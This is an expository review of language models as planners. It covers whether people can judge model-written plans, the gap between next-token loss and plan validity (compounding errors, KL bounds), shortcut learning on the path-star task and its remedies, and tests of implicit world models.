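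The distinction is still useful for deciding what to test. *Large Language Models* (2023), a position paper, considers it helpful whether or not one accepts the evidence from the brain. A parser can test a plan's form and a validator can test the rest, whether or not the model uses separate parts for each. Mahowald and colleagues' verdict on the models themselves is more dated, because it rests on GPT-4 and earlier systems, and later training has made models much better at reasoning.

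### Can readers tell which plans work?

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues compared readers' judgments of plans with the results of running them in VirtualHome, a simulated home. They gave language models 88 household tasks, such as "get glass of milk", each with an example plan for another task. For each model, ten people said whether the steps would complete each task. A plan counted as executable if the simulator recognised all its actions and objects and could carry it out.

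| Source of the plans | Readers' approval | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 49% | 26% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on household plans | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 78% | 8% |
| People | 70% | 100% |

Readers approved of the largest model's plans more often than the human ones, although almost none of the model's plans ran in the simulator. The readers may still have been right about most of them. The models wrote free text, and a person can follow an instruction such as "microwave the chocolate milk" even if the simulator has no such action. Many of the plans therefore failed because of their format. The human writers had to build their plans from a fixed menu of actions, which made some of them look incomplete. GPT-2's higher executability is also misleading, because most of its executable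 plans repeated the example from the prompt.

However, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues found that readers sometimes approved plans with missing steps because they filled in the obvious steps themselves. For "go to sleep", for example, GPT-2 wrote only "go to bed".

These models date from 2019 to 2021, so their percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparison between the two versions of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 is still relevant to fine-tuned planners. Training on plans in the simulator's format raised executability by 40 percentage points but readers' approval by only 15, so the gain in approval reflected less than half of the gain in executability.

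*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied whether people trust plans they are about to rely on. Its 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant showed a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans or correct the actions, but a group of 63 could do neither, so everyone in it judged the same plans. The table shows, for each plan, how many of these 63 trusted it to give a correct outcome and how often it did.

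| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | correct | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. Across all 248 participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and trust in it was only 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust. A tutorial had explained that each step could produce only one action, but the plan put both trades into one step, so the assistant always skipped one. Trust in the credit card plan was more reasonable, because that plan usually worked despite its flaw. The trip plan was sound, but it usually failed because the assistant picked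 an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out.

He et al. suggest that the plans' clear structure and plausible wording misled people. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because no group saw the same flaws in a badly written plan. Participants may also have trusted the assistant in general, or not checked the plans closely. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered average plan quality because some people introduced errors into correct ones.

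Readers did better in a small study with explicit rules. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, and paid a bonus for correct judgments. Half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong. Participants judged 76% of its plans correctly before learning whether they worked, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In such a small world, a reader can follow every ball from room to room, as a validator does.

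## What a low next-token loss does and does not guarantee

Training software reports next-token loss and token accuracy during fine-tuning, but checking whether the planner's plans are valid requires a separate test. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni assumed from the outset that the training figures would differ from the validity of the finished model's plans. Simple arithmetic shows how large the difference can be and when it must be small.

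### How a small loss can hide invalid plans

The argument against relying on the loss is that a model can have a small loss and still write many invalid plans. This follows if the loss adds up over tokens, most tokens in a plan are routine, a few determine whether the plan works, and a plan is either valid or invalid, with nothing in between.

Most of the line "0.00700: (stack b c)" from the three-block plan is easy to predict. The time stamp is 0.002 higher than the one before, the colon and brackets are the same in every line, and the "b" follows from "pick-up b" in the previous line. Only "stack" and "c" depend on the goal and on where the other blocks are, but the loss gives them no more weight than the punctuation.

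Some evidence suggests that ordinary text is similar. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens depended much on distant context. Perplexity on those tokens correlated strongly with performance on other tasks (−0.96), while perplexity on the rest was almost unrelated to it. The paper compiles other people's results and does not test its own model of errors, so this evidence is only suggestive for plans.

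Suppose each action in a plan takes 20 tokens, one of which names the block to move. A model gets that token right 90% of the time and the other 19 right every time, so its token accuracy is 99.5%. A plan of 11 actions works only if all 11 block names are right, and the chance of that is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%.

The token accuracy in this example depends on the format as well as the model. If each action took only 5 tokens, the same choices would give a token accuracy of 98%, and 31% of the plans would still be valid. With 20 tokens per action, a drop in token accuracy from 99.5% to 99% would mean that the model chose the right block only 80% of the time, and the share of valid plans would fall from 31% to 9%.

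Two models with almost the same loss can also differ greatly in how often their plans are valid. Validity further depends on whether the program decodes greedily or samples, which means picking each token at random with the probability that the model gives it. The table compares two models on plans of 11 actions, with the difficult positions scattered at random. The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

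| Probability of the right token at decisive positions | Average loss there | Valid with greedy decoding | Valid with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at every position | 0.105 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.99 at nine positions in ten, 0.38 at the tenth, where a wrong token gets 0.62 | 0.106 | 31% | 44% |

Averaged over all 20 tokens of an action, either loss gives a perplexity of about 1.005, very close to the perfect score of 1.

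### Errors that compound

Bachmann and Nagarajan give a minimal version of a common criticism of models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong when the text before it is correct, the chance of reproducing a correct text of L tokens is:

```
P(exact match) ≈ (1 − ε)^L
```

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per token has a 22% chance of writing a 150-token plan without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an 86% chance. Neural network pioneer Yann LeCun has used this argument to call models that generate text token by token "exponentially diverging and doomed".

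The formula gives the chance of reproducing one particular text. Using it to predict whether a plan is valid assumes that only one plan is acceptable, that the error rate is constant, and that no mistake can be corrected.

As in the five-delivery example, a problem can have many acceptable plans. A model that writes each of the 120 one-at-a-time delivery orders equally often matches any given reference plan only 0.8% of the time, so the formula can greatly underestimate how often a model's plans are valid.

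The assumption of a constant error rate matters just as much. A model with 99% token accuracy on 100 reference plans of 150 tokens each gets 150 of the 15,000 tokens wrong. Greedy decoding reproduces 99 of the plans exactly if all the errors fall in one plan, and none if every plan contains at least one error. The 22% from the formula is the intermediate case in which errors fall independently. Errors measured under teacher forcing are enough for this comparison because the model's own text matches the reference until its first mistake.

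Experiments suggest that errors are not independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with one correct output. Whole-sequence accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then fell to zero faster than independent errors would allow, which implies that earlier steps affected the error rate of later steps. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) traces a wrong token to an internal error that has grown past a threshold, and also rejects the assumption that these errors are independent.

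Arbuzov and colleagues, by contrast, expect accuracy to fall more slowly than the formula predicts. They argue that routine tokens become easier to predict as text accumulates, and that the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text and may level off. That number is unlikely to level off in a plan, because a longer task usually requires more choices about what to move and where.

The model can correct some mistakes. If it writes "stack b a" while A is clear, it can write "unstack b a" next and continue, and the plan is valid but two actions longer. It cannot correct "pick up B" written while the hand holds C, because the failed action stays in the plan. Even after a correctable mistake, the model must continue well from a situation that may never have appeared in its training. Plans from an optimal planner contain no detours to learn from, though plans from a satisficing planner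 such as Probe may.

There is evidence that models perform worse after making mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge needed for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, and models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning in writing before answering reduced it.

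The same work points out that small gains per step also compound. Under the simple formula, a model with 99% accuracy per token has an even chance of completing 69 tokens without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 tokens.

Bachmann and Nagarajan regard compounding errors as a failure to carry out a plan. A checker that caught each error and backtracked might still extract a good plan from a model that fails this way. They are more concerned that a model may never learn to predict the decisive tokens, in which case the checker could not help.

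### Why validity can seem to jump

The compounding formula also implies that steady improvement in per-token accuracy can look like a sudden gain in plan validity. The table applies the formula to plans of three lengths, assuming that errors are independent and only one plan is acceptable.

| Token accuracy | 50 tokens | 150 tokens | 450 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.05% | almost 0% |
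| 98% | 36% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 61% | 22% | 1% |
| 99.5% | 78% | 47% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 86% | 64% |

For the 150-token plan, raising per-token accuracy from 95% to 98% increases validity by only 5 percentage points, while raising it from 98% to 99.9% increases validity by 81. At 95% accuracy, validity is about 0.05%, which would almost certainly show up as zero in a test of 100 problems, so early progress would not appear in the results.

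*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this reasoning to explain "emergent abilities", skills that appear abruptly as models get larger. The researchers tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only a completely correct answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance rose smoothly. On a larger test set, the small models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks at all, scored above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but the approximation matched the general shape of their results.

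Counting wrong digits also has a drawback, because it can understate how far off an answer is. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The Blocksworld plan with "stack b a" is similar.

The choice of score does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, measuring both accuracy and the probability given to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Both began to improve only once the loss from general training had fallen below a certain level.

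A jump in planning validity is therefore weak evidence that a model has suddenly learned to track the state. Comparing validity with token accuracy throughout training, which the Teriyaki experiment makes possible, helps distinguish a change in the model from an effect of scoring.

### The case for the loss

Bachmann and Nagarajan also set out a defence of next-token prediction. Under the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. For any planner that writes only valid plans, some next-token predictor would therefore write the same plans with the same probabilities. Writing from left to right does not in itself rule out perfect planning.

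A stronger defence shows that a low enough loss guarantees valid plans. For a given problem, let q(y) be the probability that the reference is plan y, and let p(y) be the probability that the model writes y when a program samples from it. Assume that every reference plan is valid. Then:

```
P(valid) ≥ Σ q(y) · p(y)/q(y) = E_q[ exp(−log(q(y)/p(y))) ]
         ≥ exp( −E_q[ log(q(y)/p(y)) ] ) = exp(−KL)
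```

The sum covers only the plans that can occur as references. The model may also write other valid plans, so its validity can be higher than this sum. The second line uses Jensen's inequality (the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the expected loss on the whole plan minus the minimum possible expected loss. A perfect imitator would still have that minimum loss because it could not predict which of several plans the planner had chosen. If the planner always gives the same plan for the same problem, the minimum is zero and KL equals the expected loss. The bound also holds for averages over a set of problems, again by Jensen's inequality.

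The KL for a whole plan is the average KL per token times the number of tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1.5 nats over 150 tokens, which guarantees that at least 22% of sampled plans are valid. For the same length, an excess of 0.001 nats per token guarantees at least 86%.

The compounding formula gave the same percentages for error rates of 1% and 0.1%, because −log 0.99 is almost 0.01. But here they are minimums, and they hold even if errors are not independent or the error rate varies. They also hold when the model generates a plan from its own previous tokens, even though the loss is measured with teacher forcing. A model that gives whole reference plans a high probability rarely makes a first mistake, so it rarely has to continue from one.

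*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds on work by Qin and Springenberg to give a closely related proof that fine-tuning on correct answers raises a lower bound on a model's success rate. The proof uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. If the reference plans are valid, the share of the model's plans that are valid is at least 1 − KL. This bound is 85% at 0.15 nats, but at 1.5 nats it is negative and so uninformative.

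When each problem has a single reference plan, greedy decoding reproduces that plan exactly if the model's loss on the whole plan is below ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A loss below ln 2 means the plan has a probability above one half. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so every token must also have a probability above one half. Each token is therefore the most probable at its position, and greedy decoding selects it.

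The model from the previous section that writes "stack b a" had a loss of 0.95 nats on the reference plan, so at least 39% of its sampled plans are valid. But this loss is above the ln 2 threshold, and greedy decoding gives the invalid plan every time.

A low average loss also limits how many problems can reach the threshold. If the average is 0.15 nats per plan, at most 22% of the problems can have a loss of ln 2 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.15. Greedy decoding therefore solves at least 78% of them. At an average of 1.5 nats, every problem could have a loss above ln 2, so the average no longer guarantees that any are solved.

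### Valid plans with a terrible loss

A model with a high loss does not imitate the reference planner, but it may still write valid plans. Suppose that the reference plans always make the five deliveries in order from van 1 to van 5, but a model nearly always makes them in reverse and gives the reference plan a probability of one in a million. Its loss is 13.8 nats, which guarantees only that it writes a valid plan with a probability of at least one in a million, yet every plan it writes may be valid.

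The unavoidable minimum makes the measured loss larger than the KL. If the references list the deliveries in random order, even a perfect imitator has a loss of 4.8 nats. Using that loss as the KL would give a guarantee of only 0.8% for a model whose plans all work. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that KL generally cannot be measured, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind the training text. The measured loss only sets an upper limit on it. When a planner produces one fixed reference plan for each problem, the minimum is zero and the loss equals the KL.

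Even with a known KL, an average can be misleading. Suppose a model reproduces 99 out of 100 plans with certainty but has a loss of 150 nats on the last. Its average loss is 1.5 nats, which guarantees only that at least 22% of its plans are valid, although the true figure is at least 99%. If it gave the last plan a probability of zero, the average would be infinite and the guarantee would fall to 0%.

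The bound is also hard to meet. Guaranteeing 99% validity on 150-token plans requires an excess loss below about 0.00007 nats per token. Longer plans require an even lower excess loss per token, because the total grows with the number of tokens.

Chen, Huang and colleagues observed this growth when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. KL at the end of training rose in proportion to sequence length, but another measure, which they call coverage, did not. Coverage measures how often the model gives an answer from the training distribution less than 1/N of its probability in that distribution. This matters if a program can make about N attempts and keep the best. In one experiment, KL improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the version with the lowest KL was not the most likely to succeed within many attempts. For small numbers of attempts, KL predicted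 success about as well as coverage did. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt the loss mainly when a validator can choose among many plans.

The guarantee also applies only to problems like those used to measure the loss. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on plans of 3 to 16 actions, then tested them on problems needing 17 to 32. A low loss on the shorter plans puts no limit on the loss for the longer ones. Researchers could measure the loss on long reference plans and apply the guarantee there, but running a validator on the model's own plans for the same problems would show more directly whether those plans are valid.

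### Imitating a planner

The bound starts from a loss the model has already reached. Researchers in imitation learning, where a model learns from an expert's recorded demonstrations, study how many demonstrations the model needs to reach that loss. For a fine-tuned planner, the expert is the classical planner, each token is a step, and the reward is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise.

In an older analysis by Ross and Bagnell, the guarantee weakened in proportion to the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is not inevitable with the loss used to train language models. If the expert always gives the same answer to the same problem, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

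```
expert's validity − model's validity ≤ 8 · log(2M/δ) / n
```

Here n is the number of demonstrations and M is the number of models training can choose from. The length of the plan does not appear in the formula. In the proof, Foster and colleagues count the sequences that contain any disagreement with the expert, rather than adding up the mistakes at each step. They get the same count whether they follow the expert's text or the model's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement.

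The result explains how error depends on length, but it doesn't give a useful percentage for a large model. If we count every possible setting of 1.7 billion 16-bit parameters as a separate model, log M is about 19 billion. We would then need more than 150 billion plans for the bound to guarantee anything. More refined counting can give smaller numbers, but the theorem also assumes that one of the available models imitates the expert perfectly and that training finds the model with the lowest loss.

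Foster and colleagues tested the theory on several tasks. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between the model and the expert did not grow with the number of steps. But in a language task, where the model had to close all the open brackets in a sequence in the right order, it failed more often as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences. This task resembles planning more than the other two do, because the last bracket opened must be the first closed, just as the hand must remove the top block of a tower before the one below it.

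When none of the available models can imitate the expert perfectly, sequence length can again affect the error. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, construct cases in which a good model exists but next-token training selects one whose error grows with length. They also prove that no objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this in the worst case. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but the one they analyse requires too much computation to use in practice.

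A model could plausibly imitate the planner perfectly in Blocksworld, where a simple procedure solves every problem. This is less plausible in domains where the planner has to search, because a transformer does limited computation for each token and the search may take far more. In those domains, Rohatgi and colleagues' result is a reason to expect validity to fall as plans get longer, but it is a worst-case result and does not predict how fast.

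### Errors that remain after training on correct text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate and show that a model can be expected to produce some errors even if its training text contains none. They focus mainly on false statements from models trained on general text, but their theorem covers any set of valid and invalid answers, including plans.

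They compare writing answers with the simpler task of recognising valid ones. In this second task, half the answers come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the test, and an answer counts as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. If V is the largest number of valid answers for any prompt, then:

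```
error rate when writing ≥ 2 · (error rate when recognising) − V/E − δ
```

Every invalid plan the test accepts has a probability above 1/E, so if the test accepts a large share of the invalid plans, the accepted ones together make up a large share of what the model writes.

The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. It compares how often training answers pass the test with how often the model's own answers do. Ordinary training tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss.

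The theorem is most informative about arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained on it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern from which to infer them. A plan's validity follows from the action rules. A model that had learned those rules could recognise invalid plans, and the theorem's lower bound on its error rate would then be near zero.

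Another example from Kalai and colleagues is closer to planning. A trigram model, an old type of language model, predicts each word from only the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The pronoun is too far back for the model to use, so it gets at least half of these completions wrong however long it trains. A planner that used only the last few words of its plan would have the same trouble working out which blocks are clear. A transformer can use the whole text, but it may still fail to calculate the state from it, as Sarrof and colleagues found for actions with conditional effects.

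For plans, the V/E term can make the theorem uninformative. V is the number of valid plans for the problem that has the most, and E is the number of plausible errors for the problem that has the fewest. The five deliveries have more than 168 million valid orders, so if the test set also includes a very small problem, V/E could exceed 1 and make the theorem's lower bound on the error rate negative.

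The theorem also concerns calibrated probabilities, which greedy decoding does not preserve. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, observes that a model must sometimes err if it gives every possible text some probability. This is true of sampling, but greedy decoding can turn a model that is right with probability 0.9 at every decisive position into one that is always right.

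Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can avoid errors entirely by answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Teriyaki's training set contained no examples of such answers, because it paired every prompt with a complete plan.

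## How a model can predict the next token well without learning to plan

A low enough loss guarantees valid plans, but Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that next-token training always reaches a loss that low. They describe a failure that arises during teacher forcing, before the model generates its own text and errors can compound. The model doesn't learn to predict the few tokens that require foresight, even on the same kind of problems it trained on. Its token accuracy can still be high, because the other tokens are easy to predict from the correct preceding text.

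### A task in which only the first step is hard

Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with the path-star task. Several arms lead out from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of all the connections in random order, and has to write the route. This example has three arms:

```
connections: 90>31  17>42  29>74  8>63  17>5  74>12  42>8  17>29  5>90
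start: 17    goal: 31
route: 17 5 90 31
```

It is easiest to solve by working backward from 31. Only 90 leads to 31, only 5 leads to 90, and 17 leads to 5. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) points out that working forward takes just as many steps but requires keeping track of every arm at once.

Under teacher forcing, however, the model can get most of the route right without working in either direction:

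| Token to predict | Correct route so far | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | choose among three connections that begin with 17 |
| 90 | 17 5 | find the one connection that begins with 5 |
| 31 | 17 5 90 | find the one connection that begins with 90 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the one-step lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The lookup is simple, so the model learns it quickly. After that, the later tokens have almost no loss, and the model learns little more from them. If the model had to predict 90 without seeing the 5, it would have to learn to trace one step back from the goal, which is part of what it needs to choose the first step.

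That leaves the first step as the only source of training signal, and it is a poor one. To predict it correctly, the model has to trace back correctly all the way from the goal. An error at any point makes the answer wrong, so a partly correct method has no lower loss than a useless one. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search would be much shorter if the model were biased towards using the same operation at every step.

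Suppose a graph has five arms, each nine steps long. A model that relies on the lookup guesses the first step and gets the other eight right, so its token accuracy is (0.2 + 8)/9, or about 91%. But only 20% of its routes reach the goal, because after a wrong first step it follows the wrong arm to the end. If token errors were independent, the same token accuracy would leave 43% of routes correct. Here each error falls in a different route, so the errors make more routes wrong.

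The loss is a better warning sign. It is log 5, or 1.6 nats per route, so the bound in the previous section guarantees that at least 20% of sampled routes are valid, and exactly 20% are. Averaged over the nine steps, though, the loss corresponds to a perplexity of only 1.2. A checker could reject wrong routes until the model guessed the right arm, but then the checker would be doing the planning.

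### What the models did

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer called GPT-Mini, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but different node numbers. The table shows the percentage of routes that were entirely correct. Arm lengths include the start node. The last two columns show results for GPT-2 Large with changes to its training.

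| Graph | Guessing | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | Route written backward | Correct route hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
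| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |

With ordinary training, no model did meaningfully better than guessing, which succeeds 1/d of the time on a graph with d arms. Writing the route backward turns every step into a single lookup, and GPT-2 Large then solved almost every problem. The last column shows results when placeholders replaced the correct earlier tokens during training, so the model had to predict the whole route from the graph alone. This removed the shortcut and sometimes worked very well, but often made the task too hard to learn. Under this method, Mamba failed on every graph and GPT-Mini failed on all but the simplest.

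Further tests support the explanation. When the researchers put the first node of a random arm into the text, the models followed that arm at least 96% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, wherever it led. When they supplied the correct first node, GPT-Mini's accuracy barely fell even on arms of 40 nodes, so compounding errors did not cause the failures. GPT-2 Large did no better than guessing when trained to predict only the first step. The shortcut uses up the training signal that might have led to a solution, rather than displacing a solution the model would otherwise have found.

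These are small, old models on an artificial task, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. The failure's relevance to a fine-tuned planner depends on the domain. In Blocksworld, the unstack-and-rebuild recipe needs little foresight, because each block to stack can be found with a short lookup in the goal. The bottom block of a tower is the one the goal does not place on any other, and each later block is the one the goal places on the block just stacked. Choosing a truck's first road is much more like the path-star task, because the right choice depends on where the road eventually leads.

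### Changing what the model predicts

Researchers have responded by training models to predict more than the next token. In multi-token prediction, the model has an extra output for each additional token it predicts. At the start node of the example, a two-token model has to predict both 5 and 90 from the same text, so it cannot use the 5 to look up 90. When the model writes a route, it uses only its ordinary next-token output.

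Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With 500,000 training examples, training to predict two tokens gave 100% accuracy, while next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. They agree that next-token training is at fault, but dispute that the shortcut explains the whole failure. To test this, they used a binary tree, which branches at every step of the route, so the previous node never determines the next. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data, but multi-token training was still better in most settings.

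They also proved how the extra prediction helps in a simplified two-layer transformer, on graphs with two arms of three nodes. The trained model works backward from the goal. Its first layer focuses on the goal, and its second finds the node that leads to it, which is the correct first step. In next-token training, both layers affect the same prediction, so their training signals get mixed. The second output has to predict the goal from the first layer alone, which gives that layer its own training signal. Once the first layer has found the goal, the second only has to match the goal to the node connected to it.

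The proof covers only a single step of tracing back, the shortest possible case. The evidence for longer routes is experimental, from a standard eight-layer transformer that showed similar attention patterns on graphs with five arms of five nodes. The benefit varies by task. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true or false values that satisfy a set of conditions, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. On Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

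Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, question whether predicting more tokens is the right remedy, since a model can find shortcuts for those too. They target the model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the next token's probabilities. During training, a small extra network predicts the next internal state from the current one and the next token. An ordinary transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't need to keep a complete summary of the situation. The extra objective rewards it for keeping one. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model meets both this objective and next-token prediction perfectly, its internal state contains everything in the earlier text that helps predict the rest.

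On the path-star task, with the original 200,000 training graphs, their method solved close to 100% of problems on all three shapes they tried, up to seven arms of seven nodes. Multi-token prediction and two related methods each failed on at least one shape. On Countdown, their method scored 58.7%, slightly above the 57.3% for multi-token prediction over the same distance and well above the 33.1% for ordinary next-token training.

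### Changing the data instead

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, disputes the central premise that next-token training itself causes the failure. Frydenlund reproduced the failure, then changed how the task was presented. A GPT-style model learned the task in every trial when each arm's connections stayed together in order and the start and goal came before the graph. This is weak evidence against the premise, because the correct first node is then always the same distance before the goal in the list of connections, and the model can find it by counting.

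Part of the problem was overfitting. The model almost never saw the same graph with two different goals, so it could learn accidental patterns. Adding such pairs helped some kinds of transformer, including one that used teacher forcing, learn from shuffled connections, though only in a minority of trials. Frydenlund also proved that a GPT-style transformer can represent a correct solution, so the difficulty lies in learning it.

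In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), GPT-style models did learn the task from shuffled connections. Several unrelated changes worked on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier route tokens during training
- training on graphs whose arms branch like trees
- using nodes partway along an arm as goals
- mixing arms of different lengths

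Frydenlund attributes these results to task decomposition. If the goal is sometimes only two steps away, the model can learn a short trace first and then extend it. The last two changes leave the one-step lookup fully available, so the shortcut alone does not prevent learning. Learning depends on whether the data contain easier versions of the hard step.

Training sets for fine-tuned planners often mix short and long plans, as in Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn's work. However, each of Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the graphs' arms became longer or more numerous, on graphs with at most five arms of 15 nodes and after 100 million training examples. A model can learn to look ahead on this task through next-token training, but only inefficiently.

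Frydenlund also doubts that the task is about planning. In one experiment, the models had to pair the first and last nodes of each arm before writing the route. They identified both sets of nodes but usually failed to match them, even though matching only requires following connections and involves no choice. They struggled to follow a chain of connections without writing down the steps.

A model can avoid this problem if it is allowed to write those steps down. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) reject the premise that a model must produce its plan in a single pass. They trained small transformers with ordinary next-token loss on the separate steps of a planning procedure. A program stored the output of each step and gave the model only what it needed for the next one. The models solved more than 99% of Blocksworld problems. However, the training examples spelled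 out how to unstack and rebuild the blocks, so the models learned to carry out a procedure that someone else had devised.

### Do ordinary models look ahead?

Another disputed premise is that a model trained only to predict the next token has no reason to represent later ones. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describe an experiment called Future Lens, in which Pal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The classifiers could predict tokens two or three places ahead from the activity of the model's middle layers.

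The evidence from Wyatt and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that the model is "actively planning ahead". Ordinary text is full of set phrases, and a model that is about to write the first word of one may already represent the rest. Two or three tokens is also less than one line of a Blocksworld plan. In a similar test on children's stories, Teoh and colleagues looked up to 20 tokens ahead and found that the internal states of an ordinary next-token model carried less information about distant tokens than those of a model trained with their method. Both tests show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose the next token.

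### Legal turns without a coherent map

A model can also choose legal steps almost perfectly even when its output seems to reflect a false picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers from scratch on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

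The models' routes suggested that they had learned the city's layout. Nearly 100% of the next turns they rated most likely were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

But legal next moves are weak evidence, because different situations often allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

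They therefore also tested whether a model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. A model with a correct map always would. In a second test, they replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, and checked whether the complete route was still valid.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same continuations allowed | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
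|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 5% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their program added a false street only when no real one could explain a turn. Even for the random-walk model, the map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they randomly corrupted turns in correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

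Later work has softened this conclusion for the random-walk model. Teoh and colleagues trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. With ordinary next-token training, the model then allowed the same continuations in 65% of cases and completed 85% of routes with 75% detours, so some of the original weakness came from stopping training early. With their own method, the figures were 71% and 95%.

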